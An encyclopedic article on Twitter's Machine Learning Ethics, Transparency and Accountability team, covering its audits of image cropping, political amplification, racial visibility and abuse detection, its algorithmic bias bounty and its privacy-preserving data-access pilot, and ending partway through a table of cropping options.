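# Twitter's META team: internal audits, publication and outside participation as a way to change the company's algorithms

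## What was the META team, and how was its openness supposed to change Twitter?

The Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team was a group of engineers and researchers at Twitter, the social media company now named X. It studied whether the company's automated systems harmed people or treated some groups worse than others, and it published much of what it found, including results that embarrassed Twitter. The team had no connection with Meta, the company that owns Facebook. It ended in November 2022, in the layoffs that followed Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter.

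The systems META studied used machine learning, which means they learned their behavior from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They chose which tweets people saw first and which part of a photograph appeared in a preview. META's approach was based on the idea that studying these systems openly, with outsiders taking part, would improve them.

### The team and its people

META was part of Cortex, Twitter's central machine-learning organization. Cortex's platform group supplied the software libraries that product teams used to build their models, according to Twitter's advertisement for a *Product Manager* in that group. A team in Cortex therefore had a way to reach models across the company, though other teams owned them.

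*Director, ML Ethics Transparency and Accountability (META)*, Twitter's job advertisement for the head of the team, described a group that combined machine learning with social science, policy, law and user research. The director's job was largely to persuade. The director would help colleagues see the trade-offs between business metrics and fairness, discuss those trade-offs with senior leadership and maintain partnerships with academics. The advertisement did not list authority to stop a product from launching among the director's duties.

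Gizmodo (2022) dated the team's formation to 2021. It probably began earlier, since Twitter advertised for a director to lead researchers and engineers who were already in place. The mathematician Luca Belli co-founded the team and led its research, according to his profile at the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Twitter chose Rumman Chowdhury, who had run responsible AI work at the consultancy Accenture, as the team's director. In an interview with Tech Brew, *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*, she said that she left Accenture in November 2020 to found Parity AI, a startup meant to ease companies' internal audits of their models, and that Twitter hired her and her team about two months later. The Next Web's *Twitter will reveal how its algorithmic biases cause 'unintended harms'* (2021) dated her appointment to February 2021. Jutta Williams, who had worked on privacy and data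 protection at Google and Facebook, was the team's product lead. By April 2021 the two were signing the team's public announcements together.

### Ranking, saliency and audits

Twitter at first showed people tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. In 2016, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), the company began to order this main feed, the Home timeline, by predicted relevance and to include some tweets from accounts the reader did not follow. Models estimate how likely a reader is to like, share or comment on each tweet. The ranking system then weights these estimates to score the tweets and places those with higher scores closer to the top.

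Showing a single tweet can involve dozens of models and fixed rules, which run in parallel and feed into one another, according to *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024), a case study of Twitter. The paper also cites earlier findings that making one model fair does not necessarily make the whole system fair. An auditor therefore has to inspect each part and also measure whose tweets people actually see.

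A saliency model, trained on recordings of human eye movements, predicts which part of a picture people will look at first. Twitter started using one in 2018 to crop photographs to a uniform size. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes the procedure. The software lays a grid of points over the image, and the model gives each point a score. If the scores on the left and right halves are nearly symmetrical, the software crops to the center. Otherwise it crops so that the highest-scoring point stays in view. When a picture shows two people who will not both fit, a slight difference in score can determine which of them is cropped out of the preview.

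An algorithmic audit systematically tests what an algorithm does to different people or different kinds of content. It is internal when the algorithm's owner runs it. Twitter had done an internal audit of its cropping model before using it. Staff placed two faces from different demographic groups in one image, in random order, and noted which face held the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups and found no racial or gender bias. But they did not publish the test, and in September 2020 users began posting examples in which the preview appeared to favor white faces over Black ones. Anyone could look up these examples, but people outside Twitter could not inspect the test, so it did little to answer them. Twitter called the failure to publish an oversight in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020).

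### What an insider can see

An internal auditor's advantage over an outsider depends on the system. Anyone could test the cropping by posting pictures, and one user ran a 92-trial experiment that way. The Home timeline is much harder to study from outside because each person's feed is different, and only the company has the record of what everyone was shown.

Twitter also had a control group that outsiders could not reconstruct afterwards, because it had kept a randomly chosen 1 percent of its users on the chronological feed when it introduced ranking in 2016. Huszár and colleagues used this group, which included nearly two million accounts active each day, to measure amplification, the extra reach that ranking gives to a tweet. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022) used viewing counts and approximate locations for tens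 of millions of users in the United States.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* relied on volunteers, in groups as small as 51 far-left and 92 left or center-left participants. It estimated that the algorithm amplified far-left accounts for far-left readers by 21.8 percent, with a range of uncertainty from 5.0 to 42.6 percent. Outsiders can do better with enough resources. In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed, an experiment covered in Pixel Envy's *The Political Effects of Twitter's Feed Algorithm*. It ran for seven weeks, whereas Twitter's control group had been in place for years. Twitter does have an advantage over outsiders, but it lies more in scale, duration and cost than in being the only one able to study the question.

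Insiders also lack some of the data needed to test for bias. Twitter did not ordinarily collect its users' race, so Belli and colleagues used the racial make-up of counties instead. Twitter told the US standards agency NIST that most standard tests for bias require demographic information that technology companies often avoid collecting for privacy and ethical reasons. The usual substitutes, such as guessing race from surnames or relying on people who volunteer the information, introduce their own biases.

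### The initiative of April 2021

On April 14, 2021 Twitter announced a company-wide program called Responsible Machine Learning, or Responsible ML. META led it, together with a working group from the technical, research, product, and trust and safety teams. The program had four "pillars", which Marketing-Interactive's *Twitter analyses algorithms after being called out for image cropping bias* sets out:

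- taking responsibility for the company's algorithmic decisions
- equity and fairness of outcomes
- transparency about those decisions and how the company arrived at them
- enabling agency and algorithmic choice, meaning more say for users over what algorithms do for them

Twitter also promised to publish three analyses within months, a commitment that was easier to hold it to. Rappler listed them as a study of gender and racial bias in the image-cropping algorithm, an assessment of whether the Home timeline's recommendations were fair across racial subgroups, and a study of how the company recommended content of different political ideologies in seven countries.

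Voluntary publication of this kind was unusual. Google had forced out Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethical AI team, and in February 2021 it fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell. Later that year, Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's internal research to the press. Clark (2021) wrote in the newsletter *Import AI 250* that companies very rarely acknowledged such problems and then published serious technical work on them. The earlier example Clark recalled was IBM's response to a 2018 study of bias in face analysis. Mitchell praised Twitter's initiative.

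### The theory of change

A theory of change sets out the steps by which an activity is expected to produce a desired result. The chain below is a reconstruction of META's theory from pieces in its public blog posts, papers and interviews, with a statement supporting each link.

1. **Insiders have the data.** In its post on the political audit in October 2021, Twitter said that outside researchers would ideally have the raw data, but that sharing it without compromising users' privacy was extremely difficult. Somebody inside therefore had to do the first analysis.
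2. **Audits yield credible evidence.** Public argument about Twitter's algorithms had run largely on anecdote and suspicion. Huszár and colleagues hoped that their measurements would contribute to an "evidence-based debate".
3. **Publication creates pressure and lets others check.** In the April 2021 announcement Twitter said that sharing its findings, including unsuccessful attempts at fixing problems, would help to hold the company accountable.
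4. **Outsiders find what insiders miss.** Kyra Yee, a META researcher, wanted a formal way for the public to submit concerns that were not yet on the team's radar, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). The team's contest for finding bias, held that summer, grew out of the same thinking.
5. **Users decide where no answer is right for all.** After the cropping audit, the company concluded in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) that how to crop an image "is a decision best made by people".
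6. **Products change.** Chowdhury told Tech Brew that a team inside a company has a special responsibility to "drive product changes", and that she would be disappointed in a job that consisted only of publishing papers, since academics can do that.

Besides adding labor, outsiders could help find problems that Twitter might otherwise miss. Chowdhury told Casey Newton, in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, that companies often respond only to the loudest voices. Serious problems can linger because the people affected know nobody at the company, or because the harm is spread so thinly that individual users do not notice it. An internal team that works only from the complaints it receives will miss these problems too.

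Getting from evidence to a decision is harder than the list makes it look, because an audit compares a system with a baseline, and people disagree about which baseline to use. In its comments to NIST, Twitter distinguished statistical bias, a departure from the world as it is, from societal bias, which reflects injustice in the world. Its example was software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Defenders of one such model responded to findings of racial disparity by saying that it merely reflected actual arrest rates. Civil rights groups objected to reproducing those rates at all. Better measurement would not have ended that dispute, because the two sides were using different baselines.

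Letting users decide is one way around such a disagreement. It works well for cropping, because a person who chooses how a photograph appears settles the question for that photograph. It works less well for ranking, because a reader who switches to a chronological feed changes their own timeline but has almost no effect on how widely a politician's tweets spread in everyone else's. If ranking favors one party, someone at the company still has to decide whether that is a fault and what to do about it.

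META also planned ways to change products that needed no publicity. Chowdhury told Tech Brew that the owners of each model would answer a questionnaire to help sort it into high, medium or low risk. Her team would then work with them to test the model for the problems their answers had raised. META was preparing training for engineers and a set of tools, the Responsible ML workbench, that they could use to assess their own models. Chowdhury wanted Twitter to catch harms before they reached users, which would reduce the need for published audits of systems already in use. Advance checks are easier for everyone, but they can miss problems that develop later. Twitter itself warned NIST that a model can drift after launch, as people respond to what it shows them and it learns from their responses.

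Twitter's representatives did not all describe the initiative's purpose in the same way. Two weeks after the launch, Lauren Culbertson, the company's head of US public policy, told a Senate subcommittee that Twitter hoped to improve its service, but that its "overarching goal" was more transparency and a contribution to the field of technology ethics (*Testimony of Lauren Culbertson*, 2021). Publishing an audit would itself serve that goal, whereas by Chowdhury's standard an audit fails unless it leads to changes in the product. The company left room for both views in its April announcement, where it said that the most valuable applications would be improvements to Twitter but cautioned that the results might not always lead to visible changes.

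The published findings could change the product only if Twitter's leaders acted on them. Publication could embarrass executives, but META had no way to make them act. Chowdhury knew this when she took the job. Of the three things she looked for in an employer, she put access to leadership first, followed by how the company measured success and how it reacted when something went wrong. She had found Twitter's chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, receptive, and he approved the bias contest. "If leadership is dedicated to it, they will find the money," she told Tech Brew. Newton was warier. He wrote in Platformer in November 2021 that teams like this are fragile, and that one that leaders are eagerly hiring for can soon lose its people to budget cuts or disappear in a reorganization.

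## What did the audits of Twitter's own systems find?

Between May 2021 and November 2022, Twitter's researchers published audits of its image cropping, its ranking of political content, the visibility of tweets from counties with different racial make-ups, and its detection of abusive language. The first three were the analyses Twitter had promised in April 2021. All four found differences in how the systems treated people or content, but several results depended heavily on how the researchers measured them.

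### Image cropping

Yee and colleagues argued that cropping each image around its single highest-scoring point magnifies small differences. If one face in a group photo scores slightly higher than the rest, Twitter's system crops the photo around that face every time someone posts it. They called this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the highest-scoring option, but left measuring it to later work.

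To test whether the model favored some groups, the researchers gathered photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they joined a random photograph from each side by side and noted which one contained the point the model scored highest. They repeated this 10,000 times per pair, which gave a margin of error of about one percentage point. Twitter's unpublished pre-launch test had used only 200 trials per pair, which gave a margin of about seven points, so it could easily have missed a racial gap of the size the new audit found.

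The researchers judged the model by demographic parity, which requires it to choose members of two groups at equal rates. The parity ratio divides the rate for the less favored group by the rate for the more favored one. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and a model fails if its ratio is below 1 by more than a tolerance the auditor chooses. The table below shows the results that Yee and colleagues and Twitter published, and the ratios calculated from them.

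| Comparison | Times chosen, out of 100 | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 58 to 42 | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | 54 to 46 | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | 57 to 43 | 0.75 |
| White and Black men | 52 to 48 | 0.92 |
| White women and Black men | 63.5 to 36.5 | 0.57 |

Twitter's public summary gave the first result as an "8% difference from demographic parity", meaning that the model chose women eight points more often than an even split. Put another way, it chose men only 72 percent as often as women, which sounds much worse. Users had complained that the cropping favored white people over Black people and men over women. The audit supported the complaint about race but found that the model favored women over men.

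The racial result also depended on joining the photographs. When the researchers scored each photograph separately and then compared the top scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. The preference for women over men remained. The model was evidently responding to the whole picture, not just the faces. Yee and colleagues suspected that contrast was responsible, because most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. The 92-trial experiment that a Twitter user ran in 2020 fits this explanation, because it used a white background and the model favored Black faces. The researchers called the explanation speculative and said it would not excuse the disparity.

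Some users had also complained that previews showed women's bodies instead of their faces, an automated version of the "male gaze", the depiction of women as sexual objects for men. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, all tall images likely to show the body. In each group, at most three crops missed the head, and those landed on things like jersey numbers and badges. They found no evidence that the model had learned a male gaze, but described the analysis as preliminary.

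Outside researchers found many more such crops in a different set of pictures. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane tested 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, standing in front of logo-covered backdrops. Twitter's software produced crops resembling the male gaze in 138 of them, or 41 percent. The rate ranged from 19 to 79 percent across the seven albums the photographs came from. Google's cropping tool cut into the face in only three, and Apple's model never missed the face, but the researchers warned against concluding from one set of photographs that those systems were better.

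The two findings are compatible. Both teams traced the bad crops largely to lettering and logos. Prabhu and colleagues deliberately chose photographs of events with many logos, because the examples that users had posted came from similar events. Their 41 percent is therefore not an estimate for Twitter as a whole, but Twitter's random sample is weak evidence about the kind of picture that had prompted the complaints. Yee and colleagues also acknowledged that a crop of a woman's chest can demean her even if a sponsor's logo caused it.

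Prabhu and colleagues also repeated the race and gender test, using standardized portraits arranged in very tall images. Twitter's model chose white women over Black men in 448 of 500 trials, or 90 percent, compared with 63.5 percent in Twitter's own audit. They found that changing the lighting, the background or the shape of the image could radically alter the results, so a company could easily produce whatever numbers it wanted. The audits give good reason to think the model treated groups unequally, but the exact percentages depend as much on the pictures as on the model.

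Yee and colleagues concluded that even perfect parity would not have made the cropping acceptable. A model cannot account for what a picture means to the people who see it. For example, cropping out the darker-skinned of two people has a different meaning in a picture of software engineers than in a picture of criminals. The researchers recommended that Twitter stop using saliency to crop photographs.

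### Politics on the Home timeline

Twitter kept 1 percent of users on the chronological feed as a control group. Huszár and colleagues compared this group with a sample of 4 percent of the remaining accounts, which had the ranked feed.

They defined the reach of a set of tweets as the number of people who saw at least one of them. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Amplification then compares reach in the two groups, adjusted for their different sizes:

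amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached − 1) × 100%

If a party's tweets reach 2 percent of people on the chronological feed and 3 percent of people on the ranked one, their amplification is 50 percent. Amplification of 100 percent means that ranking doubles their reach.

The researchers applied this measure to tweets posted between April and mid-August 2020 from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six of the countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party on the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43 percent for the Liberals and 167 percent for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom, it was 112 percent for Labour and 176 percent for the Conservatives. In Germany, the difference between the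 main parties was not statistically significant.

Being in government does not explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed in the United Kingdom but were in opposition in Canada. The audit also found that far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to a common belief that the algorithm favored extremists.

Among individual politicians, however, the researchers found no statistically significant link between party and amplification. Ranking amplified some politicians by as much as 400 percent and reduced the reach of others.

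Two parties can differ in amplification even when their members do not, because a party's reach counts each reader only once. Suppose that each party has two politicians, who both reach the same 100 people on the chronological feed. Ranking then doubles every politician's reach to 200. The first party's politicians still reach the same people as each other, so the party's reach rises to 200. The second party's politicians no longer share any readers, so its reach rises to 400. Every politician's amplification is 100 percent, but the parties' figures are 100 and 300 percent.

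The audit therefore showed that ranking brought right-wing parties' messages to a larger additional audience, but not that it gave a typical right-wing politician more of a boost than a left-wing one. The party figure is probably more relevant for anyone worried about how many voters hear from each side. A candidate who wants to know whether the algorithm puts them at a disadvantage would care more about the individual figures.

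Huszár and colleagues also studied tweets linking to news articles from outlets with a large US audience. The findings here were weaker and depended on who had classified the outlets. Under the ratings of AllSides, a company that rates media bias, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. Under the ratings of a second company, Ad Fontes Media, the partisan left had notably low amplification, at 10.5 percent, while most other categories differed little. Among individual outlets, Fox News got more amplification than its category as a whole, but Breitbart, also on the right, got less.

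The two groups in the experiment affected each other, because people on the chronological feed still saw tweets that people on the ranked feed had found and shared. This probably made the groups more alike, so the researchers expected their figures to understate the true effect. Twitter had also used comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking over the years, so the experiment changed the system it was measuring. The audit did not establish why the differences arose. Parties may use Twitter in different ways, and ranking tweets by predicted engagement may give some of those uses more reach than others.

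### Later audits of X

Outsiders have since studied the feed without access to Twitter's control group. Most of their studies date from after Musk's takeover, and the company has changed the algorithm, so the studies can show whether a similar tilt appears with other methods but cannot confirm the 2020 figures.

In a 2023 experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 users in the United States to either X's ranked feed or its chronological feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded what each feed contained. Conservative posts were 19.9 percent more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, compared with 3.1 percent for liberal posts. Posts from news organizations were 58 percent less likely to appear in the ranked feed.

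The experiment also measured whether the feed changed people's opinions, which Twitter's audit had not done. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved toward conservative positions on several current issues, but their party loyalty did not shift. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because people had begun to follow conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and kept following them after it was switched off.

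Two other teams used artificial accounts around the 2024 US election. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 accounts that never liked or replied to anything. Some followed nobody, to show what X recommends to a new user. Among the 20 users X recommended most to these accounts, right-leaning users made up 30 percent of the exposure and left-leaning users 13 percent. Accounts that followed partisan sources saw more of their own side.

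*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, a 2025 study of Twitter before it became X, describes a common criticism of automated audits: recommendations partly reflect what users have responded to, so an audit that leaves out user behavior cannot show what the algorithm itself favors. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this objection by running 1,120 accounts in which a language model played a person with a set background and political outlook, and chose which posts to like and whom to follow. Using a measure of amplification adapted from Twitter's audit, they found that the ranked feed amplified right-leaning content relative to the chronological feed but did not significantly amplify left-leaning content.

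Findings from outside the United States are less clear. The *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, which had 463 volunteers in France, found that the algorithm favored like-minded accounts for people on the left. For center-right participants, it made like-minded accounts less visible and amplified accounts further to the right. That group had only 33 members, and the estimates were very uncertain.

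Other distinctions may also matter more than the one between left and right. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked users how posts from each feed made them feel. Posts selected by the engagement-based algorithm left people with a better opinion of their own political side and a worse one of the other. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists further audits that found amplification of toxic posts and of content from low-credibility sources, neither of which Twitter's audit had covered.

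### Race and visibility

The audit of racial bias in the Home timeline appeared in November 2022, 19 months after Twitter promised it. Since Twitter did not know its users' race, Belli and colleagues asked whether people in counties with larger Black or white populations got more or fewer views. They assigned each user to the US county where that user logged in most often and took each county's racial make-up from census data.

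People who have many followers or tweet a lot tend to get more views. The researchers therefore divided each user's views by the product of their follower and tweet counts, adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. They called a user "amplified" if the result was above the national median. Unlike the definition in the political audit, this one involves no comparison with a chronological feed. The figures show who got more views under ranking, but not whether ranking was the cause.

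The researchers then fitted a straight line relating a group's share of a county's population to the share of amplified users there, weighting counties by their number of Twitter users. The slope was 0.052 for the Black population and −0.145 for the white population. If a county's Black population share were 10 percentage points higher, its share of amplified users would be about half a point higher. The same increase in the white share would lower it by about 1.5 points. Neither result suggests that people in counties with larger Black populations got less visibility.

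Race also explained little of the variation between counties. The Black share of the population accounted for less than 1 percent of it. The white share accounted for 9.5 percent in the weighted analysis and 1.3 percent when every county counted equally.

The paper is inconsistent about one of these results. Its text describes the association between Black population and views as not significant, but its table gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.032 to 0.073 for the weighted slope and 0.036 to 0.083 for the unweighted one. Neither interval includes zero, so by the usual standard the association is statistically significant, though small. Twitter released the county data with the paper, so others can check the calculation.

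A larger problem is that a pattern among counties may not hold among people. A county with a large Black population could have many amplified users, none of them Black. The researchers also did not separate the effect of race from that of living in a city, and they studied only about a week of tweets.

### Abuse detection

The audit of abuse detection found a way to check for unfair treatment without data on race or other personal characteristics. It examined a model that scored English-language tweets for "marginal abuse", meaning content that was unpleasant but did not break Twitter's rules. Twitter did not recommend high-scoring tweets to people who did not follow the author. A harmless tweet that the model wrongly scored high could therefore reach fewer people, and earlier research had found that such models make this mistake more often with tweets by or about marginalized groups.

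Auditors usually decide in advance which groups to check, and may overlook some. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) started from the model's mistakes instead. They took tweets that human reviewers had already labeled, picked out those the model had wrongly treated as abusive, and trained a second, simpler model to predict these mistakes from the words in each tweet. They then looked for affected groups using the 350 words, out of about 6,300, that most strongly predicted a mistake.

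Many of the words on the list were terms for identities, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "deaf". Others were slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed, or words like "racist" that people use to object to abuse. The list also included the names of countries, political terms, and swear words that can serve a harmless grammatical purpose, as they often do in African American English.

The likely cause was that Twitter had oversampled tweets that looked abusive to get enough examples of abuse for its training data. As a result, words such as "gay" appeared in abusive tweets more often in the training data than they would have in a random sample, and too rarely in harmless ones. The researchers added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing the keywords and retrained the model. They left political and sexual terms for later work.

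Their main measure of false positives was the probability that the model would score an abusive tweet without a given keyword higher than a harmless tweet containing it. For a perfect model, this probability would be 1 for every keyword. The gap between the best and worst keywords fell by about a sixth, from 0.317 to 0.264, while overall accuracy declined only slightly. But performance got worse for some keywords, and the researchers could not work out why. They had no reliable way to calculate confidence intervals for the gap, so part of the improvement may be due to chance. They described the gains in fairness as minimal.

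The method also treats the human reviewers' judgments as correct, although reviewers can have the same biases as the model. And because it looks for the most common mistakes, it can miss serious harm to small groups. More training data may not help with reclaimed slurs, because whether such a word is abusive often depends on who is using it and to whom, and the model saw only the text of a single tweet.

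## How did the team involve outside researchers and users?

User complaints led to the cropping audit, and META looked for ways to make outside scrutiny a regular part of its work. Academics worked on Twitter's audits as paid consultants, anyone could download some of the code and data, and contestants won money for finding harms in the cropping model. The team also argued that users should have more control over what the algorithms did for them.

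### Tests by users

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture on Twitter to show that the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognize a Black colleague's face and erased him from the call. Twitter cropped the picture's preview to show only Madland, who is white. He posted about that too, and over the weekend other users tested the cropping on people of different races, genders and ages.

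*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses its title as the term for cases like this, in which people notice a problem while using a system, draw attention to it and test possible explanations. Twitter's users built on one another's results and challenged them. A few employees joined in, but the users' tests contradicted their suggestions. People who complained that the software cropped out women's heads mostly acted alone, with little discussion. Shen and colleagues think this kind of auditing may work best when users collaborate.

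They also argue that Twitter's pre-launch test missed the racial bias because the company had not anticipated how people would use the system, though the test's small size could also explain it.

Users posted striking examples, which do not show how often a problem occurs. One user pointed this out at the time, according to Yee and colleagues, and another ran the 92-trial experiment in response to the same concern. Users were good at raising the question, but META's much larger test was needed to estimate the size of the disparity. The users were also unpaid, and Chowdhury told Tech Brew, in *How Twitter decided to open up its image-cropping algorithm to the public*, that companies were "essentially getting free labor" from such people.

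### Consultants, code and data

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote the political audit, worked for Twitter as a paid consultant. Such an arrangement lets academics use records that a company cannot publish, but the company decides whom to hire.

Twitter released the code for its cropping audit in May 2021 so that anyone, not just people it had chosen, could reproduce the work. The cropping model itself was already open source. For the political audit, Twitter could safely share only aggregate data. It acknowledged in *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* that this limited other researchers' ability to replicate the findings or conduct their own investigations. Outsiders therefore had less access to the system examined in the political audit, although they needed Twitter's help more to study it than to study the cropping model.

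### Analyzing data without receiving it

META's answer to this problem was a partnership with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source privacy software. Twitter announced it in January 2022. The aim was to let outsiders analyze Twitter's internal records without ever receiving them. The United Nations' *The UN Guide on Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Official Statistics* (2023) describes how the system works:

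1. The company loads its data onto a server running OpenMined's software, PySyft, and gives a researcher an account.
2. The researcher runs calculations on the data remotely, without seeing the data or the intermediate results.
3. When the researcher asks for the final result, the software adds random noise to it, so that the answer reveals little about any one person. This technique is called differential privacy.
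4. Each answer uses up part of a "privacy budget", which limits how much the researcher can learn. The software keeps a separate budget for every person in the data.

The first milestone was to reproduce the political audit on synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble the real ones. The largest synthetic dataset had about a billion rows. Twitter hoped to make the real data available afterwards. The pilot showed that the software could keep track of millions of individual budgets, but the UN guide still classed the project as a proof of concept in 2023. Reproducing a result on synthetic data tests the software but does not provide independent evidence that the original audit was right.

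In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft, Twitter and OpenMined agreed to develop the technology as part of a larger project under the Christchurch Call, an international effort against online extremist content that followed the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand. Weeks later, Musk bought Twitter and cut META. Luczak-Roesch (2022) wrote in *What does Elon Musk's Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?* that the entire team New Zealand had planned to work with was gone. Musk also shut down Twitter's research API, an interface for collecting data from the platform, according to *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP).

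By November 2023 OpenMined had installed the technology at LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion, and four outside researchers had used it to study the platforms' recommendations, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that they found the top 10 percent of Dailymotion's videos received 75 percent of its recommendations, while LinkedIn distributed content more evenly. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) mentions a similar collaboration with Twitter in the same phase, but the British case study lists no installation there.

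Beers and Toner argue that companies can no longer treat privacy as a conclusive reason to refuse access. But the owner of the data could still reject any question a researcher proposed, so Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to cooperate with important research they would rather decline.

### The bias bounty

Many technology companies run "bug bounties", which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. META adapted the idea to look for unfairness and other harms, and Twitter called the result the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. The team had about four weeks to prepare it for DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, could enter between July 30 and August 6, 2021.

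Twitter gave contestants its saliency model and the code that turned the model's scores into crops. Contestants had to describe a harm and supply a dataset that demonstrated it. Prizes totaled $7,000: $3,500 for first place, $1,000 for second, $500 for third, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalizable entries. Some users thought this was far too little, and The Verge's *After accusations, Twitter will pay hackers to find biases* noted that Twitter would pay $7,700 for a single security flaw that let someone take over an account.

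Scoring was the hardest part to design because people disagree about what is harmful or fair, whereas it is usually clear whether an attacker can break into a system. The rubric awarded points based on the type of harm, such as stereotyping or psychological harm, how much damage it did and how many users it affected, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*. Contestants could earn more by explaining why a bias would hurt a community, or by showing that it affected more than one marginalized group. The rubric covered both bad crops of ordinary pictures and images that a malicious user might design to exploit the model.

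The four judges were Ariel Herbert-Voss, a research scientist at OpenAI; Matt Mitchell, a technology fellow at the Ford Foundation; Patrick Hall, a scientist at a law firm specializing in AI; and Peiter "Mudge" Zatko, Twitter's head of security. The judges and Twitter's legal and risk teams commented on the rubric before the contest. Hours before the deadline, the contest had only eight entries. By the next morning it had about 32, and META's staff had less than 48 hours to read, analyze and grade them before the judges made their decisions.

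Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize. He used an image generator to create realistic faces, varied their physical features and checked which versions the saliency model scored higher. Two versions of a generated face have more in common than photographs of two different celebrities, so this method makes it easier to tell which features raise the score. Kulynych found that the model favored faces that looked slim, young and stereotypically feminine, with smooth skin of a light or warm color. He said his entry had "plenty of limitations" because the contest left too little time for rigor. But he thought the speed was worthwhile, since a bounty could reveal possible harms before anyone had spent years proving them.

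The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) describes the other winning entries:

- HALT AI, in second place, found that the software sometimes cropped out people with gray hair or dark skin, or in wheelchairs.
- Roya Pakzad, in third place, used bilingual memes to show that the model favored Latin script over Arabic.
- Vincenzo di Cicco, who won the prize for innovation, found that it favored emoji with lighter skin tones.

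The contest supports META's belief that outsiders find things insiders miss. The team's audit had examined race and gender, and within a week contestants found evidence about age, disability, body weight and language. Their evidence was less thorough than the audit's, but it gave META new questions to investigate.

The rubric may have steered contestants away from some of the most serious harms. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of the scoring but objected to awarding points for the number of people affected. The people most harmed by algorithms often belong to small groups. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, said the rule would discourage researchers from looking for problems that affect trans people. Members of META also thought some important entries scored too low, so they created honorable mentions for them during the judging.

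Twitter took a limited risk with the contest. The model was already public, which eased executives' worries about trade secrets, and Twitter had partly retired it three months earlier, although it still cropped pictures on the desktop site. Nobody got to examine the models that ranked the timeline. A bounty would also be harder to run for ranking, because many of the harms people worry about there result from the design. Kulynych's example was an algorithm that spreads clickbait to maximize engagement, which may have no bug to report because it is doing what the company built it to do.

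### Later bounties

Chowdhury hoped to make the contest a permanent program at Twitter, but the company's rules described it as a one-off. Bias Buccaneers, an outside group set up to organize more of these contests, involved Microsoft, Twitter, Splunk and Oracle in its first bounty and hoped to hold at least two more in 2023, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation.

Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit Chowdhury co-founded, later announced ten bounties over a year, with support from Google's charitable arm. The first offered $10,000 in prizes for models that could predict whether a prompt would lead a language model to give a factual, biased or misdirected answer. It is unclear how many of the other nine took place. Contestants in the first bounty were building a tool for assessing language models in general, whereas Twitter's contestants had examined a model the company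 was using.

An outside organizer can continue its work after one company loses interest, but it has no power to change that company's products. In its summary of a report on bounties, the Algorithmic Justice League argued that organizations need internal systems to assess reports of harm and act on them. It also warned that the platforms running security bounties typically let the target company keep reports secret.

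### Giving users control over cropping

Bounties let users point out problems. Algorithmic choice goes further and lets them decide for themselves. Yee and colleagues compared several ways to do this for photographs:

| Option | Who decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Crop around the highest-scoring point, as Twitter did | The software | A tiny difference in score can determine who appears |
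| Choose a point at random, favoring high scores | The software | The same picture may look different each time |
| Crop around an average of high-scoring points | The software | The crop may center on the gap between two people |
| Offer the user several high-scoring points | The user, from the software's shortlist | None of the points may be suitable |
| Let the user choose any point | The user | Every picture takes extra effort |
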